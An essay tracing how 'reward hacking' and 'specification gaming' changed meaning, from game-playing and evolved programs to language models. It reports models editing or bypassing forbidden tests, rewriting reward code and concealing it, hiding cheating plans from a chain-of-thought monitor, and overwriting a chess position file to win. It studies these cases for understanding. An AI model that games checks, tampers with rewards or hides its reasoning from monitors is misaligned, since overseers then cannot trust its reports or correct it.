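# The changing meaning of "reward hacking" and "specification gaming"

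## What do the terms mean, and how can such terms shift?

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are names for a failure in which an AI system scores well on whatever its makers measure without doing what they wanted. Both phrases entered common use between 2016 and 2020, mostly for programs that played games or steered simulated robots. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Using the same terms for both obscures how the newer cases differ from the older ones.

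OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program ended up circling a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

In the other case, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks with falsified tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs a program and checks the result, and the researchers had altered some of these checks so that no correct program could pass. They instructed the models, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, and also told them to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 met one such test while working on scikit-learn, a machine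 learning library. It reversed the check, from "is not" to "is", and left a comment explaining why the original could not hold. The model was right that the test was wrong, but it had still broken the instruction not to modify tests.

Both the boat program's behaviour and the edited test are now called "reward hacking", but in different senses. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that the term sometimes covers only the exploitation of a reward during training, and sometimes any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training. The boat program fits the narrow sense because it scored highly on a flawed training reward through unwanted behaviour. The edited test fits the broad sense, which includes any cheating on a task by an AI system. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines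 "specification gaming" as satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as does *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Read strictly, though, this definition fits the boat better than the edited test, because the literal instructions in the second case included the ban.

### Reward, policy, proxy and intent

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a function scores what it did with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-reward actions more likely. The program's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

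For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it writes in response. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, which in slightly simplified notation is:

J(θ) = E[ r(o) ], with q drawn from D and o drawn from π_θ(· | q)

Here q is a prompt from a collection D, π_θ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, o is the policy's output for that prompt, r(o) is the reward, and E stands for the average. The formula reflects what the designer hoped for only as far as r captures it.

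Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to fix a bug. It succeeds in 20, fails in 75, and in the other 5 writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. If r is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25. Each of those 5 attempts earns the same reward as a real fix, so training can raise the average by making either more common. Gui (2026) makes the general point in *Coding or Cheating?* that training reinforces behaviour that meets the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

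A proxy is what is measured or rewarded in place of what people want. The game's score was a proxy for winning the race. Intent is what the designer or user wanted, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Krakovna and colleagues give a small example of a proxy that failed to match intent. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A designer could add conditions, such as requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the blue block, but each is easy to forget until a policy exploits its absence.

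The word "reward" can mislead. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person receives and probably wants. In the formula, it is a number that the training procedure uses to change the policy, and the program doesn't have to observe that number, let alone want it.

### What a language model has learned before its first reward

The boat program started with no knowledge of boats or races, whereas a language model goes through other training before reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the stages in order: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning against checks that a program runs.

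In pretraining, a network learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

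Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example instructions. Preference tuning then uses comparisons between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two answers they prefer, a second neural network learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective".

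In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a sum matches or the tests pass. Gui describes how developers build such exercises for coding. They take a bug report and its fix from a public software project, restore the project to its state before the fix, give the model the report, and then run tests that the model has not seen. Passing the tests approximates a correct repair. Known ways of getting the reward without fixing the bug include changing or deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and making the program exit early with a success signal.

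Before any reward has shaped the model's behaviour, its pretraining text will have included a great deal about cheating, such as exam rules, doping scandals, tax loopholes and programmers' complaints about colleagues who switched off a failing test. The model can therefore already state correctly whether deleting a test is what the user had in mind. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, contrasts this with CoastRunners. The boat program had no general knowledge of how humans meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was hacking anything, while current models can describe which behaviours are undesirable and why. A model's ability to give such a description does not settle whether it uses the same knowledge when it edits a test.

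### How a word comes to cover more

Word meanings commonly widen through broadening and metaphor. In broadening, speakers drop one of the conditions for using a word, as when "holiday" stopped referring only to religious festivals. In metaphor, they apply a word to something new that resembles what it already describes, as when the top of a nail came to be called its head. Over time, people stop noticing the resemblance.

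*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes how the meaning of "generative model" shifted in machine learning. The term traditionally meant a model of the probability distribution of the data, p(x), or of data and labels together, p(x, y). Later authors used it for anything that produces realistic-looking output, which obscured the fact that some of the newer systems could not infer one part of the data from another. The paper suggests that the field's rapid growth may be partly to blame, since newcomers who do not know the earlier terminology are more likely to redefine it, but adds that experienced researchers do so too.

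It also warns of "suggestive definitions", which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* explains in its summary of the paper as new technical terms whose everyday meaning can carry implications that nobody has justified. "Reward hacking" may be an example, since people who hack or game a system usually know what the rules are for. The words were a fairly harmless metaphor when applied to the boat program, but they may be turning literal when applied to a language model that is given the rule and breaks it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) goes further and uses theories of crime to study reward hacking. In some of its trials, the model reads that a human auditor will review every file change. The auditor stands in for the guardian whose presence deters a thief.

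The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the broadening of words for harm "concept creep". Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, distinguish horizontal creep, in which a word extends to new kinds of thing, from vertical creep, in which it extends to milder ones. Their clearest example is "bullying". In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It has since extended horizontally to workplaces, shunning and the internet, and vertically to acts that are unintended or happen only once. One study they cite examined about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 and found that some harm-related concepts had broadened. However, an analysis of successive editions of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis found no general loosening of the criteria, although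 particular diagnoses had widened.

Haslam's scheme only partly fits "reward hacking". The term has spread horizontally, from game-playing programs in training to coding assistants at work. It has also spread downward to some less severe cases. METR counted as reward hacking several runs in which a model tried to read an answer file that did not exist, while conceding that it was unclear whether this was really cheating. But the most important change is towards more severe cases. Whereas "bullying" lost its requirement of intent, "reward hacking" never had one, and it now also covers acts that look deliberate and so, to many people, worse. The scheme does not account for this change, because *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* makes clear that vertical creep, by Haslam's definition, runs only towards the less severe.

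People also disagree about whether widening a term does harm. Critics say that a broad word hides differences, while defenders say that it brings out similarities. The philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, thinks that both sides overrate the effect, because speakers can always add a qualifier, such as "workplace" or "street" before "harassment". She thinks that widening often matters more for which problems a community treats as pressing when it allocates money and time. AI researchers do add qualifiers. Zhong and colleagues describe their cases as a form of "in-context reward hacking", and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write of "deployment-time specification gaming". But Kitsik's point about qualifiers seems to apply better to "harassment" than to "reward hacking", because "reward hacking" also suggests a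 cause. A reader who sees the term without a qualifier may assume that a faulty training reward produced the behaviour, even when researchers observed only the behaviour.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Since the label leaves so much open, it helps to ask the same things of every example.

| | Boat program | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system exploit? | A scoring rule that pays for targets, not for finishing | Its ability to change the file that checks its work |
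| Where did the objective stand? | In a training reward, the game's score | In a prompt |
| What did the system represent of the intent? | Nothing, so far as anyone can tell | It had the instructions as text; how far they figured in the act is open |
| Had anyone forbidden the act? | No | Yes, explicitly |

A system can exploit a badly chosen reward, as with the Lego block, but Krakovna and colleagues list other things it can exploit. A simulated robot used a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought the hand had grasped the object. A system might also change the mechanism that computes or delivers its reward, which is called reward tampering. *AI Finds A Way* separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, because developers must rewrite the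 reward to fix the first and repair the environment to fix the second. The paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy, since rewards and constraints together define the task.

METR points out that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. The objective there is in the prompt, and any link to a training reward is an inference about how the model was trained. In other cases, the objective isn't stated at all. In one experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model acts as a customer service agent and must send each customer a link for rating its work when the conversation ends. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. The set-up as described includes no instruction to get high ratings, so if a model sends the link more often to friendly customers, that goal comes from the model itself.

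Unaware exploitation means exploiting a flaw without representing what people intended, and knowing exploitation means doing so while representing that the action is not what they wanted. Many cases are hard to classify because a system's representation of the intent is the hardest thing to establish. Zhong and colleagues report a case in which the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but a falsified test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model, checking for cheating, accepted this justification. The researchers say they cannot tell whether Claude deliberately made it up or had misunderstood the task.

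A ban is easier to check, provided that one reads exactly what it covers. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests. All four prompts forbade changing the tests, but in this version the models could only submit code, not edit files, so that ban excluded nothing they could do. They could still write code contrived to get past the tests, and only the strictest prompt explicitly forbade that. The loosest told them to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, cheated in 92 percent of cases under the loosest prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from above 85 percent to 33. One could fairly describe some of the conduct under the loosest prompt as a bad choice between two conflicting instructions. That description does not fit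 the third of cases in which o3 cheated under the strictest prompt, nor does it explain METR's finding, on a different task, that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

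## What did the terms cover when they were introduced?

"Reward hacking" became a term in AI research for a kind of accident. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from building a machine learning system badly, and they sorted accidents by where the building went wrong. They classed reward hacking as a problem of a wrong objective. The designer writes down an objective that has a clever, easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". On this account, the designer makes the mistake before the system acts.

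Amodei and colleagues use an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot earns reward for a mess-free office, it might disable its own vision, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't point out new ones. If a designer noticed that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewarded the robot for using it, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connect the bleach case with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

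"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, which also come from a wrong objective. A robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box has still moved the box, but its objective left out the vase. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can shut its eyes and get the same reward without cleaning anything.

Reward hacking covered a wide range of cases from the start. One was advertising software that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still, so that a brief burst of clicks makes an ad permanently dominant. That example barely involves an agent, let alone a cunning one. Another was a game-playing program that interferes with the sensor counting its score. Researchers now tend to call this reward tampering and treat it separately, but Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading",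 the older name for it. Their definition does not depend on what the system knows about its designer's wishes. If a program finds a memory error in its own reward code and uses it to get a huge reward, they write, then from the program's point of view the error is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

### The boat

Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published the CoastRunners case at OpenAI under the title "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild". They had wanted a benchmark for racing games and had assumed that a player's score would reflect progress towards finishing the race.

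The exploit can start with nearly random steering. The boat hits a few targets, and training makes the steering that came before those points more likely, whether or not it brought the boat nearer the finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full course takes 100 seconds and passes 40 targets, while a circle of the lagoon takes 6 seconds and hits 3. In 100 seconds the boat can complete 16 circles and hit 48 targets, so circling scores 20 percent more than racing. The real boat also caught fire, collided with things and drove the wrong way, none of which lowers the score in this calculation.

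Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, meaning a payment along the way that is supposed to help a program learn a long task. Such payments can change which policy scores best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, a designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), for instance the distance covered along the course, and pays only for changes in it. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the payment for moving from s to s′ is:

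F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a boat gains reward for moving forward along the course and loses the same amount for moving back, going in a circle earns it nothing overall. CoastRunners instead rewarded the boat for hitting targets, so it earned the reward for three more targets with each circle.

METR observed that the boat program could not have known it was hacking anything, and the remedies that Clark and Amodei proposed help show why. They suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its runs, or training it on many games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for this one. Each remedy adds information from outside the game, and without such information the program could not have learned that the point of a race is to finish. This argument is based on what went into the training, not on an inspection of the network, but it is hard to see what an inspection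 could find that would overturn it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat's intent as "Unintentional". According to the catalogue, that label records whether the outcome was expected, so it doesn't show what the program understood either.

### An aircraft stopped with no force at all

The name varied at first. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, lists the problem as "reward gaming" and credits Clark and Amodei. It describes the challenge as building agents that "do not try to introduce or exploit errors in the reward function". The two learning algorithms it tested became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the problems in which that reward was misleading. This was expected, because neither had a mechanism for handling such problems.

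Researchers who evolve programs had seen the same thing for decades. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes, scores each copy with a "fitness function", and lets the high scorers leave more copies. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for anecdotes, most of which had been passed around by word of mouth. They received 90 and published 32. In one from 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over.

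In the aircraft case, described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Robert Feldt aimed to evolve a program that brings a landing aircraft to a smooth stop. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and a controller sets how hard the brakes press on the drums. For every ten metres of cable, the controller receives the length unwound so far and the drum's speed, and returns a brake pressure for the next ten. A simulator calculates the effect on the aircraft, and a scoring routine adds up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero. There are penalties for running past 335 metres, for too much force in the cable, for slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, and for overloading the aircraft's structure.

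Braking is hard to control because the aircraft overruns if braked too gently, and braking too hard exceeds the other limits. The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes, and the controller doesn't receive the weight of the one it is stopping.

Feldt therefore expected to wait many generations for a good controller. According to Lehman and colleagues, who date the episode to 1997, nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs were creating an enormous force when the hook caught the cable. The number was too large for the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. A recorded force of zero meant no strain on the hook, the cable or the pilot, so the scoring routine gave a dangerous landing a perfect score.

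Feldt's 1998 paper does not report the overflow. Its 80 evolved programs failed between 392 and 3,609 of 10,000 test landings, so presumably he had closed the loophole by then. The programs averaged about 100 elements each, such as inputs, constants and arithmetic operations, and the smallest had 17. That is too few to represent the concept of a pilot. Evolution could not have supplied the concept either, since it "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", as Lehman and colleagues put it. The simulator, with its scoring routine, was the only part of the system in the computer that reflected what Feldt wanted. He warned that it had to be free from errors because everything else depended on it.

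Some of the other anecdotes look much more like misconduct. GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the tests they pass. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In other experiments, the correct answers were stored in text files, and one evolved program deleted them. Because of how the test was written, that program and all its peers then got perfect scores. The behaviour is very close to that of the language model that reversed a check in scikit-learn, since both interfered with the record of what counted as right, although GenProg had only made changes and kept whatever scored well.

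Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it.

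We would call this deceiving the examiner if a person did it, but Ofria's organisms did it without any concept of an examiner, a test or a rule. So in the newer cases, evasive-looking behaviour can't by itself establish that a system knowingly exploited its task. Showing that requires other evidence, such as what the system had learned beforehand or what it reports about the task.

### From a list to a definition

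The phrase "specification gaming" comes from the same period and was first used as a label for a collection of examples. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that merged several existing ones. She used the term for a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. She applied it both to reinforcement learning agents that hack a reward function and to evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function, so on her account reward hacking was one kind of specification gaming.

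Victoria Krakovna, who compiled a list of specification gaming examples, called the category "somewhat vague" and restricted it to behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A boat that circles to collect points counts as a hack under this definition, but one that merely steers badly does not. The observer makes this distinction and doesn't need a view about what the system believes it is doing. The list had around 60 examples by April 2020 and later included language models.

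That month Krakovna and eight colleagues at DeepMind published a post whose definition is now standard. The definition keeps the idea of the list but extends "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. A simulator bug then counts as a mistake in stating the task, because the researchers assumed something false about the simulated physics. By this definition, Feldt's overflow is specification gaming even though there was nothing wrong with his list of penalties.

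The post's lead example, the flipped Lego block, comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They were training a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within seven and a half seconds. A program rewarded only for a finished stack learns nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In their published table, the program gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

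The reward function counted the brick as grasped if it was at least three centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true if the height is measured from the right point on the brick. At some stage in designing the reward, the researchers measured from the wrong point, so the arm could get the reward for grasping by flipping the brick over.

Retellings usually describe the arm as rewarded for the height of the brick's underside, as Krakovna and colleagues do, which suggests a program pushing a quantity as high as it will go. In the published table, the reward is a fixed amount for passing a threshold, so raising the underside further would earn nothing more. At 0.25 per step, the flip could earn at most 37.5 over a 150-step run, whereas Popov and colleagues report that policies averaging over 100 stack the bricks reliably. If those values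 were in force when the brick was flipped, the program's score was well short of the maximum. One of the most famous examples may therefore not strictly satisfy the 2016 definition, which requires a solution that maximises the objective.

The program's inputs contained no information about what anyone wanted it to do. They covered the angles and speeds of the joints, the distances between the fingers and the bricks, and each brick's position and orientation. The orientation data showed when a brick was upside down, which was the failure, but no input marked this as bad.

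Krakovna and colleagues also point out that someone testing a learning algorithm may welcome the flip rather than see it as a failure, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to score. They place it on a spectrum with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, and which astonished human experts and was pivotal in the game. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference is whether the specification was right. I take this to be the clearest sign that the early definitions describe a relation between an objective and people's wishes, without reference to the system's state of mind.

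### Words that implied a mind

None of these programs needed a mind to do what it did, but people often described them as if they had one. Amodei and colleagues, for example, write that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may "intentionally create work" so that it can earn more reward. Taken literally, "intentionally" implies that the robot has a plan.

To spill coffee for the sake of mopping it up, the robot must connect spills with later reward, but it doesn't have to represent that its owner would object. Hiding from people takes somewhat more, because the robot must predict that they will point out messes, but it could predict this as it would predict the weather, without representing what they want. The robot that closes its eyes, in the same paper, "may think the office is clean", which makes it mistaken rather than devious. "Intentionally" here means only that the robot acts for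 the sake of the reward, whereas knowing exploitation requires acting against a known wish.

The 2020 post goes further by comparing specification gaming to a student who gets good marks for homework by copying from a classmate. The incentives are similar, since marks reward right answers and copying produces them without any learning. But a student knows what homework is for, which is why people call copying cheating and don't admire its ingenuity, whereas the robot arm had no such knowledge. The post's other comparison, to King Midas, implies less about what the system understands, because that story depends on a badly phrased wish and would be the same whatever the granter of the wish understood.

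Lehman and colleagues likewise write of genies, lawyers who find loopholes and organisms "playing dead", though they say in the same paper that evolution has no foresight. Biologists have long used such language. In the abstract of his thesis, Feldt compares a search program that "exploits" the behaviour of software to a living system that exploits a niche, and exploiting a niche does not require intent. So the early wording was probably shorthand, and readers in the field would have understood it that way.

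In a few places, though, Amodei and colleagues seem to have had in mind a system that understands what its developers are doing. They propose planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a system could exploit but shouldn't, so that the developers can stop it if it does. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm less obviously. To do this, it would have to represent what its developers were watching for. They also propose keeping an agent from understanding how its reward is produced, which would be pointless if no agent could understand it.

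### The exploiter that understands and doesn't care

Those passages draw on an older literature about superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The exploiters in that literature varied. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until the future scores well on a function its user has defined. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building. For safety, the Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every function gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and kills them before they can press it, so that future scores very well.

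The Pump is little more than Feldt's evolutionary search with unlimited power. It selects futures by their score and doesn't need to understand anyone. Critics of this worry argued that a machine with real understanding would be safer, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous could also work out what its programmers had meant.

By 2013 writers on superintelligence had a reply, which compares such an AI to a genie that knows what its master means and does not care. It rests on a distinction in the theory of rational choice. An ideal agent of the kind they had in mind picks the action a with the highest expected value:

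EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is how highly it values that outcome. What the programmers meant is a fact about the world, so learning it changes P but not U. An agent whose U counts smiles can learn that people would hate to have their faces fixed in a grin, but it would use this knowledge mainly to predict that they will resist.

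Defenders of the genie argument held that building the AI to do what its makers mean would still require someone to write "what we mean" into U correctly at the start, before the machine was clever enough to help. They argued that the machine would not correct the goal if it came to understand its makers better later.

A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes the version held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of these writers. An AI with the goal of making humans happy puts everybody on a dopamine drip. It believes their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it "just won't care". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its academic name, "perverse instantiation". He used the term for a superintelligence satisfying the criteria of its goal in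 a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it, and he allowed that the machine might fully understand that they had meant something else.

The genie argument shows only that understanding doesn't guarantee obedience, not that agents will in practice understand and still disobey. It also assumes an agent with a fixed goal that somebody wrote out in advance, and language models are not built that way.

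### Drift or return?

Amodei and colleagues knew this literature. They mention scenarios about misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents but set them aside, arguing that accidents are easier to discuss productively through practical problems with existing machine learning. That was a sensible choice for a research agenda, since nobody in 2016 could experiment on a superintelligent agent. But it meant that "reward hacking" became familiar through examples of boats, robots and simulated creatures, while agents that knowingly exploit their objectives got less attention. Anthropic still uses the boat example to introduce specification gaming, on a page about how such gaming might develop into more worrying behaviour.

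Calling it reward hacking when a language model knowingly exploits a flaw seems less like a new use of the term than an old worry returning under a newer name. The definitions from 2016, 2018 and 2020 require a gap between the objective and the designer's intent, but none requires the system to be unaware of that gap, although the systems in the examples were.

The genie is an imperfect precedent for the case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited a test in scikit-learn. A genie follows the literal wording of a wish, but the model broke an explicit ban. The comparison would fit better if the model's real objective was something other than the instruction, perhaps a habit of getting tests to pass that it had picked up in training. That may well be right, but it is a hypothesis about the model and needs its own evidence.

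GPT-5 almost stopped cheating when Zhong and colleagues made their prompt stricter, whereas telling the genie what people want is also supposed to make no difference. A defender of the comparison could say that the prompt is part of the model's objective, so a stricter prompt is a different wish. If so, that contradicts an assumption behind both the genie argument and the 2016 definition, which is that a designer fixes the objective in advance.

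Every early definition described systems that fulfilled the stated objective too literally. The meaning changed when people began applying the terms to systems that disobey that objective. Using them for systems that know their designers intended something else returns to a concern theorists had before 2016.

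## How did the terms come to be used of language models?

Psychologists have counted how often words about harm are used, and in which senses, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI researchers' use of "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". A history of the two terms therefore has to rely on selected texts, and someone who selected different texts might date the changes differently.

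### A reward learned from people

The first language-model cases changed the terms' meaning little. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer optimises heavily against a reward model, the network that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human judgements are expensive, so they trained one large reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then used the proxies to select answers or to train a model that wrote them, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

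The simplest method they tried generates many answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method they fitted the curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score, d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d reaches 10.

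Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization and linked it to Goodhart's law. It is reward hacking in the narrow sense, since the objective is still a reward and nobody has forbidden anything. Only the kind of flaw is new. The boat program exploited a rule that somebody had written, whereas here the flaw is in a network's predictions of what people like. The language model doesn't need to know about the flaw. In the simplest method, the model doesn't change at all, and a filter selects from its outputs.

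Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a more familiar result of the same kind of reward. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants and then examined the human comparisons that developers use for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The intent is harder to identify here, since the raters did get the answers they preferred. Calling sycophancy a hack assumes that they would, on reflection, have wanted the truth.

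Victoria Krakovna's list of examples also came to include chatbots. One entry is about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 repeatedly tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. It fits badly with the standard Krakovna set in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, since it is hard to name a stated objective that the chatbot satisfied by arguing about the date. If the objective was to produce plausible text, stubborn arguments could satisfy it, but so could almost any other bad output from a language model. The case looks to me more like an ordinary error that the chatbot then refused to admit.

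### Beyond the training reward

The Anthropic paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid, Barez and colleagues, 2024) described specification gaming as learning unwanted behaviour that a misspecified training goal rewards. It placed sycophancy at the mild end of a range, with reward tampering at the serious end. The researchers trained a model on a series of exercises that it could game, first by echoing a user's politics and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Then, in an exercise they had kept out of its training, they gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change.

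The tampering was very rare, but it does not fit the definition easily. The model exploited the reward mechanism itself rather than a rater's taste, and no reward had reinforced tampering, because the model had never trained on that exercise. It seems to have generalised from the milder tricks.

Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2024) extended the term further, to behavior that arises without any change to the model's parameters. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* describes a model given the job of increasing engagement on Twitter. The model can see its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The objective is stated or implied in the prompt, and the feedback comes from the world.

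"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" defines in-context reward hacking as optimising an objective while creating negative side effects. This applied "reward hacking" to a failure that Amodei and colleagues had classed separately in 2016, under "negative side effects". A model that posts inflammatory messages to increase engagement may have done the job it was given, like the robot in their example that knocks over a vase while moving a box.

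### Models that wrote down the plan

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, let researchers see more. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied one such model while it trained on programming exercises. The paper defines reward hacking as misbehaviour caused by flaws or misspecifications in a system's learning objective. This is very close to the 2016 meaning, and the paper's cases fit that meaning because the model earned reward when its code passed the tests.

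The model found two exploits that worked across many exercises. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that made the testing software skip them. GenProg, which evolved repairs for faulty programs, had found equally crude solutions years earlier, but without planning them. This model often wrote out a plan. In one published example, it writes that the required function is hard, then considers making the checking function always return true.

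The training reward played the same role as it had for the boat program, but there was now evidence about how the system itself represented the task. The boat program left no sign of having represented what anybody wanted, whereas the language model produced text that distinguished doing the exercise from getting past the test. Whether that text reveals what caused the behaviour is a separate question, which nobody could have asked about a program that only steered.

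Baker and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and flag plans to cheat, then tried making its verdict part of the reward. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model went on exploiting the tests and stopped writing down its plans to do so. Ariana Azarbal, a researcher who has written about the two senses of "reward hacking", counts such concealment as misspecified-reward exploitation, her term for unwanted behaviour that a flawed reward reinforces during training. That seems right, because the monitor's verdict was a proxy for honest work and the model learned to score well on it by hiding its dishonest work. Hiding the plans was therefore a reward hack in the same narrow sense as exploiting the tests.

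### Winning at chess without playing it

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a chess experiment that involved no training. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues (2025) told language models to win as Black against Stockfish, a chess engine none of them could beat. Each model could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. The prompt gave the command for submitting a move and invited the model to look around first. The position was stored in a text file, so a model could overwrite it with a winning position. It could also try to interfere with the engine.

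OpenAI's o3 used such methods in 88 percent of runs, and its older o1-preview used them in 36 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not use them in any run, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did after the researchers told it that normal play would not work.

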